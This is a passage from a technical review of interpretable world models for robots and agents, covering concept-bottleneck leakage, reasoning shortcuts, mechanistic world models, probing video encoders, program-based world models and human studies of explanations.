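Suppose the storage robot's semantic module outputs one number for each object. The number is *nameable* if a person who compares its values across many scenes can give it a name, such as "locked". The name is *faithful* if it describes what the number does in the model. In this case, the number should be high for every locked object, including those with unfamiliar shapes, and the transition model should use it only as information about locking. The number offers *control* if changing it by hand has the effect its name implies.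 If someone raises it for a free blue square, the model should predict that the square will stay put, and the robot should stop trying to drag it.

| Evidence | Can a person name the part? | Is the name faithful? | Does changing the part have the named effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots of the semantic module's output | Yes, from the clusters | Partly: the clusters match the true states, but a plot can't show how the transition model uses them | No test |
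| Disturbing the interface signal in BRICKS-WM | Only the signal as a whole | Partly: the signal mainly affects the background | Only roughly, and only in imagined images |
| Routing weights in the Oxford benchmark | Yes, by the task that an expert came from | Not from the weights alone; removing experts shows whether the model needs them | No test |
| Named properties with a written reward | Yes, the designer chose the names | Indirectly, if plans for new goals succeed | Yes for the reward, but not for the dynamics |

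### How a "locked" score can also reveal an object's shape

The best-studied models with named parts are *concept bottleneck models*, most of which classify images. They score a list of named concepts, then compute the answer from the scores. *Leakage* occurs when a score carries information that the concept doesn't.

For example, suppose the storage robot must sort squares into the left bin and circles into the right. Half of the objects are squares, and half of each shape are locked. The module gives locked squares a "locked" score of 0.9, locked circles 0.6 and free objects 0.1. Counting scores above 0.5 as "locked" classifies every object correctly, but a network that takes the score as input can also distinguish locked squares from locked circles.

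*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage with the formula

$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(c;y)}{H(y)}-\frac{I(c^*;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $c$ is the score, $c^*$ the true value of the concept and $y$ the answer. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty a variable removes. Here the answer is the correct bin, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. Whether an object is locked reveals nothing about its bin, so the second term is 0. The score reveals the bin for the locked half of the objects and nothing about the rest, so it removes 0.5 bits, and the leakage is 0.5. If free squares scored 0.1 and free circles 0.3, the leakage would be 1, and the score would still identify every locked object.

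A person could easily misread these scores. A score of 0.6 looks like a 60% chance that the circle is locked, but the model gives 0.6 only to circles that are locked. For this reason, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns against reading leaky scores as probabilities. Corrections can also go wrong. If someone raises a free circle's score to 0.9 to mark it as locked, the rest of the network may treat the circle as a square and choose the wrong bin. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance.

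In Schnürer and colleagues' parallel design, the transition model already receives each object's shape, so leaking it through the semantic module would add little. But the transition model doesn't receive the other objects, and information about their positions could leak through the module. In the harder world, the module had more outputs than it needed, which left room for such a leak.

Some architectures leak more than others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models after shuffling the concept labels between images, so the labels held no information about the image or the answer. A model that still answers well must be getting information past its concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while another leaked strongly through its continuous scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured average leakage of 0.05 to 0.11 in three architectures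 and 0.002 in a fourth, with one run each. However, the fourth computes its answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low score doesn't mean that the concepts explain its answers.

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the rest of the network, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding would remove the information about shape from the "locked" score in the example, but a module with spare outputs could still encode shape in them. These results come from classifiers, and similar tests on the semantic module of a world model would be useful.

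### Wrong symbols that predict the right reward

Training can also give a symbol the wrong meaning, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*. Marconato and colleagues analysed the problem formally in 2023, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work since then. One of its examples is a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time, so its training score is perfect. If a new rule lets the car go in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the same network may hit a pedestrian it has mistaken for a red light.

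The same thing can happen in a world model with a written reward. Suppose an agent in a four-by-four grid earns 1 for reaching column 4, row 4. Tamassia and colleagues' model multiplies the probabilities of the two coordinates, so a network that swaps columns and rows predicts every training reward correctly. If the user moves the goal to column 1, row 4, the agent will head for column 4, row 1, although a new goal at column 1, row 1 wouldn't reveal the mistake.

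The swap is only one of many possible errors. To predict this reward, the network has to give the goal square the right label and each of the other 15 squares any of the 15 remaining labels. There are $15^{15}$ ways to do this, or about $4\times10^{17}$, and only one is correct.

More information can rule out the wrong labellings. Training on several goals fixes the labels of more squares, as does labelling some positions directly, which Tamassia and colleagues did. The designer can also specify a rule about actions, such as that moving right increases the column by one. A network that has swapped columns and rows will then not fit the data. This fits *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), which traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Marconato and colleagues also discuss remedies that need fewer labels, such as making the network reconstruct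 its input, but they consider finding an effective one an open problem.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani et al., 2026) shows that rules can replace most labels, if training uses them well. The model received images from small grid worlds, the complete rules of each world, and a few labels per trajectory, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. Without labels for individual cells, it learned to identify which ones contained the agent, walls or lava almost perfectly, even with only 50 training trajectories.

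Correct rules were not enough to make the symbols faithful. Another model given the same rules and labels learned only some of the concepts, and Andreoni and colleagues' own model also did poorly without certain training techniques. For example, under one rule, if the agent moves right but stays in the same cell, there must be a wall to its right. A network can satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent. The researchers prevented this by using the rule to adjust the network's predictions about walls but not its predictions about the agent.

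### Whether explanations have to be part of training

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that training has to encourage explanatory structure, because researchers can't simply extract it afterwards. They write that analysing a finished model is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*". Their clearest example is Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. They also cite an analysis which found that the internal patterns of models trained on gene activity reflected which genes are active together, not which genes regulate others. But they acknowledge successes, such as features in protein models that match known binding sites.

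Their alternative is a *mechanistic world model*, which has four parts:

$$W=(\mathcal T, Z, \mathcal M, S).$$

$Z$ is the set of variables that describe the current system, and $\mathcal T$ is the set of types they can have, such as position or mass. $\mathcal M$ is a library of mechanisms, each specifying how variables of certain types affect one another. $S$ specifies which variables each mechanism applies to. In the storage room, one mechanism might hold an object in place when a lock has the same shape, and $S$ would connect that mechanism to the variables of the red and blue squares. In a room with green locks, the mechanism would stay the same and only $S$ would change, much as in RoleWorld.

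Training would minimise prediction error plus two penalties, one to favour a small set of simple variables and mechanisms and one to favour reusing mechanisms across environments. Posner and colleagues say that no existing system has all of these features. They concede that large predictive models might develop some of them through scale alone.

Even in a complete mechanistic world model, the types emerge during training without names, so a person would have to name them and test whether the names are faithful. Complexity penalties may also not be enough to produce the intended mechanisms, because modules often fail to specialise in synthetic tests.

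The argument is also stronger for science than for supervising robots. An astronomer who wants to understand gravity learns little from an accurate description of a model with the wrong law of gravity. But an engineer who must predict what a robot will do needs a description of the model the robot uses, including its mistakes.

### Reading undivided models after training

The usual way to interpret an undivided model is to train a *probe*, a small network that predicts a known quantity from the model's internal activity. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied probes to two large video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. One probe had to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes. In V-JEPA 2, its accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through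 the network. The direction of a ball's motion became readable at the same depth.

Joseph and colleagues then suppressed attention between nearby patches and frames at this depth. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78% to 62%, but accuracy at classifying ordinary images hardly changed. This attention therefore matters for motion in particular, although nobody had designed a separate part of the model for it.

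However, they found no compact variable for direction that a person could easily edit, because the information was spread over 40 to 50 independent features. Changing the activity along one probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing it along all the probes' directions reduced the error to less than half a degree. The network also used largely different features to classify videos as possible or impossible, so it didn't seem to reuse one representation of direction for both purposes. The researchers tested control only by decoding the altered activity and did not check whether the model's predictions or a robot's behaviour changed.

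Probes have also recovered physical quantities from smaller world models. *PhyLatent* reports an $R^2$ of 0.74 for LeWM on a cube task, compared with 0.87 for its own model, which trains on physical labels. But *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) cites a case in which adding a training target for the physical state made the state easier to decode without improving forecasts.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests directly whether a readable variable changes correctly when the agent acts. In one task, the variable was the speed of a simulated cheetah. Vakalis first checked that a probe could read the current speed and could detect the real effect of different actions from the encoded outcomes. The model then predicted the outcomes five steps ahead. The table gives the $R^2$ for each test. In the last two columns, a score of 0 means the result is no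 better than predicting that the actions make no difference.

| Model and task | Current value | Real effect of actions | Imagined effect of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, cheetah (3 models) | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, cheetah (5 models) | Passed | About 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWM, spinning a hinged object (3 models) | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

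PreJEPA, a predictor that uses frozen, pretrained image features, mostly underestimated the effects of actions on speed. LeWM did worse. Its latent state as a whole moved in roughly the right direction, but the part that encoded speed changed about twice as much as it should have, and in a direction almost unrelated to the real effect. A person could therefore correctly label this part "speed" and still be misled about what the model predicts.

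The severity varied between models and tasks. The results show that researchers can detect an unfaithful name in an undivided model, but not whether separation would help, because Vakalis didn't test a separated model. The usual measures of training may not reveal the problem. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2 on one task, the agent earned less reward as the model's errors about physical variables grew, although the model still predicted reward accurately.

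Researchers who study language models often use *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's activity as a few active features out of a large set. *LpWM* (2026) is perhaps the closest equivalent for planning with world models, but it builds sparsity into the latent state during training. The set of active variables indicates the type of dynamics, and their values describe the continuous state within that type. On Push-T, LpWM also improved planning success by up to 57% over LeWM when both had predictors of intermediate size. The result supports Posner and colleagues' view that training should encourage structure, although the structure here is a general preference for sparse activity and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what each variable should mean.

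### World models written as programs

A world model doesn't have to store its rules in a neural network. A language model can write them as a program, which a planner then runs to predict the results of actions. For the storage room, the program might look like this:

```python
def next_position(obj, target, scene):
    for other in scene:
        if other.colour == "red" and other.shape == obj.shape:
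            return obj.position
    return obj.position + 0.5 * (target - obj.position)
```

Anyone who can read Python can see from the program what locks an object. If the locks in a new room are green, replacing "red" with "green" in the code updates every prediction that depends on the locks. The program still needs a list of objects, so if a neural network extracts that list from images, the extraction step can still have errors such as leakage and shortcuts.

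Andreoni and colleagues' model also uses explicit transition rules, written in logic. The researchers tested whether editing these rules has the intended effect. In the original world, stepping on a button opened a door. In a new version, the open door closed and reopened at every step and crushed any agent standing in it. The researchers replaced the rules but left the image network unchanged, and the agent solved 94.9% of the new tasks, compared with 7.2% for a version of LeWM.

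LeWM could not receive the new rules or retrain, so the gap shows the value of editable rules rather than better learning. Someone also had to supply the complete rules of both worlds. The worlds were small grids without randomness, and a single image contained all the information the agent needed. Andreoni and colleagues warn that less complete rules could make shortcuts more likely.

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model writes the rules as a program, which the system checks before accepting. The resulting programs predicted every bit of the next state correctly, and planning with them worked as well as planning with the true environment. Training a model on many such worlds also improved its performance on new ones. But the 7-billion-parameter language model couldn't write a correct program once more than about eight rules interacted. It is small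 by current standards, so larger models may handle more.

*PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs instead of using one long one. It learned models of complex Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, from a short demonstration. Posner and colleagues praise this modularity, but point out that such methods need symbolic inputs and have mostly worked in games and similar settings. *Code World Model* (2026) moves closer to realistic images by separating dynamics from appearance. A coding agent writes and maintains the rules for how the world changes, and a video model draws the result.

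A readable program can still contain the wrong rule. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested programs for an arm with two joints, where the joint angles determine the position of the fingertip. All the earlier methods it tried with three language models produced programs that moved the fingertip as if it were a free point. The paper's own method generates several candidate programs, fits their constants to data and keeps the one that best predicts held-out sequences.

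Checking a model's predictions doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a planner beat a language model 29–1 at Connect Four using programs that the language model had written and that predicted every tested transition correctly. But the paper distinguishes this accuracy from adequacy for play, since a program that passes its checks can still lose games.

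### Whether people can use these models

No published study appears to have tested whether a separated world model helps people predict or correct an agent's behaviour. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar complaint about papers on concept bottlenecks, which promise interpretability but "rarely test this in human studies". The two closest studies did not use a separated world model.

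In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) added a second model to DreamerV3, which does not separate dynamics from semantics. The second model runs backwards and generates an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act as intended. In a randomised study, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simple game and had to identify what had changed in the environment. Those who saw the generated images were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who didn't and one in 16 for random guessing.

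This is good evidence that people can benefit from a world model that has no built-in separation between dynamics and semantics. However, Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents so narrowly that small changes would confuse them. They also didn't test whether participants could use what they learned to correct an agent.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen next in a simple one. The players answered all eight questions correctly when given a graph of how the numbers of different units affected one another, and four of eight when given a standard measure of which inputs mattered most. The researchers fitted the graphs to the behaviour of agents that had no world model, and describe the study as exploratory. They leave it to future work to let experts edit a graph and see how the agent's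 behaviour would change.
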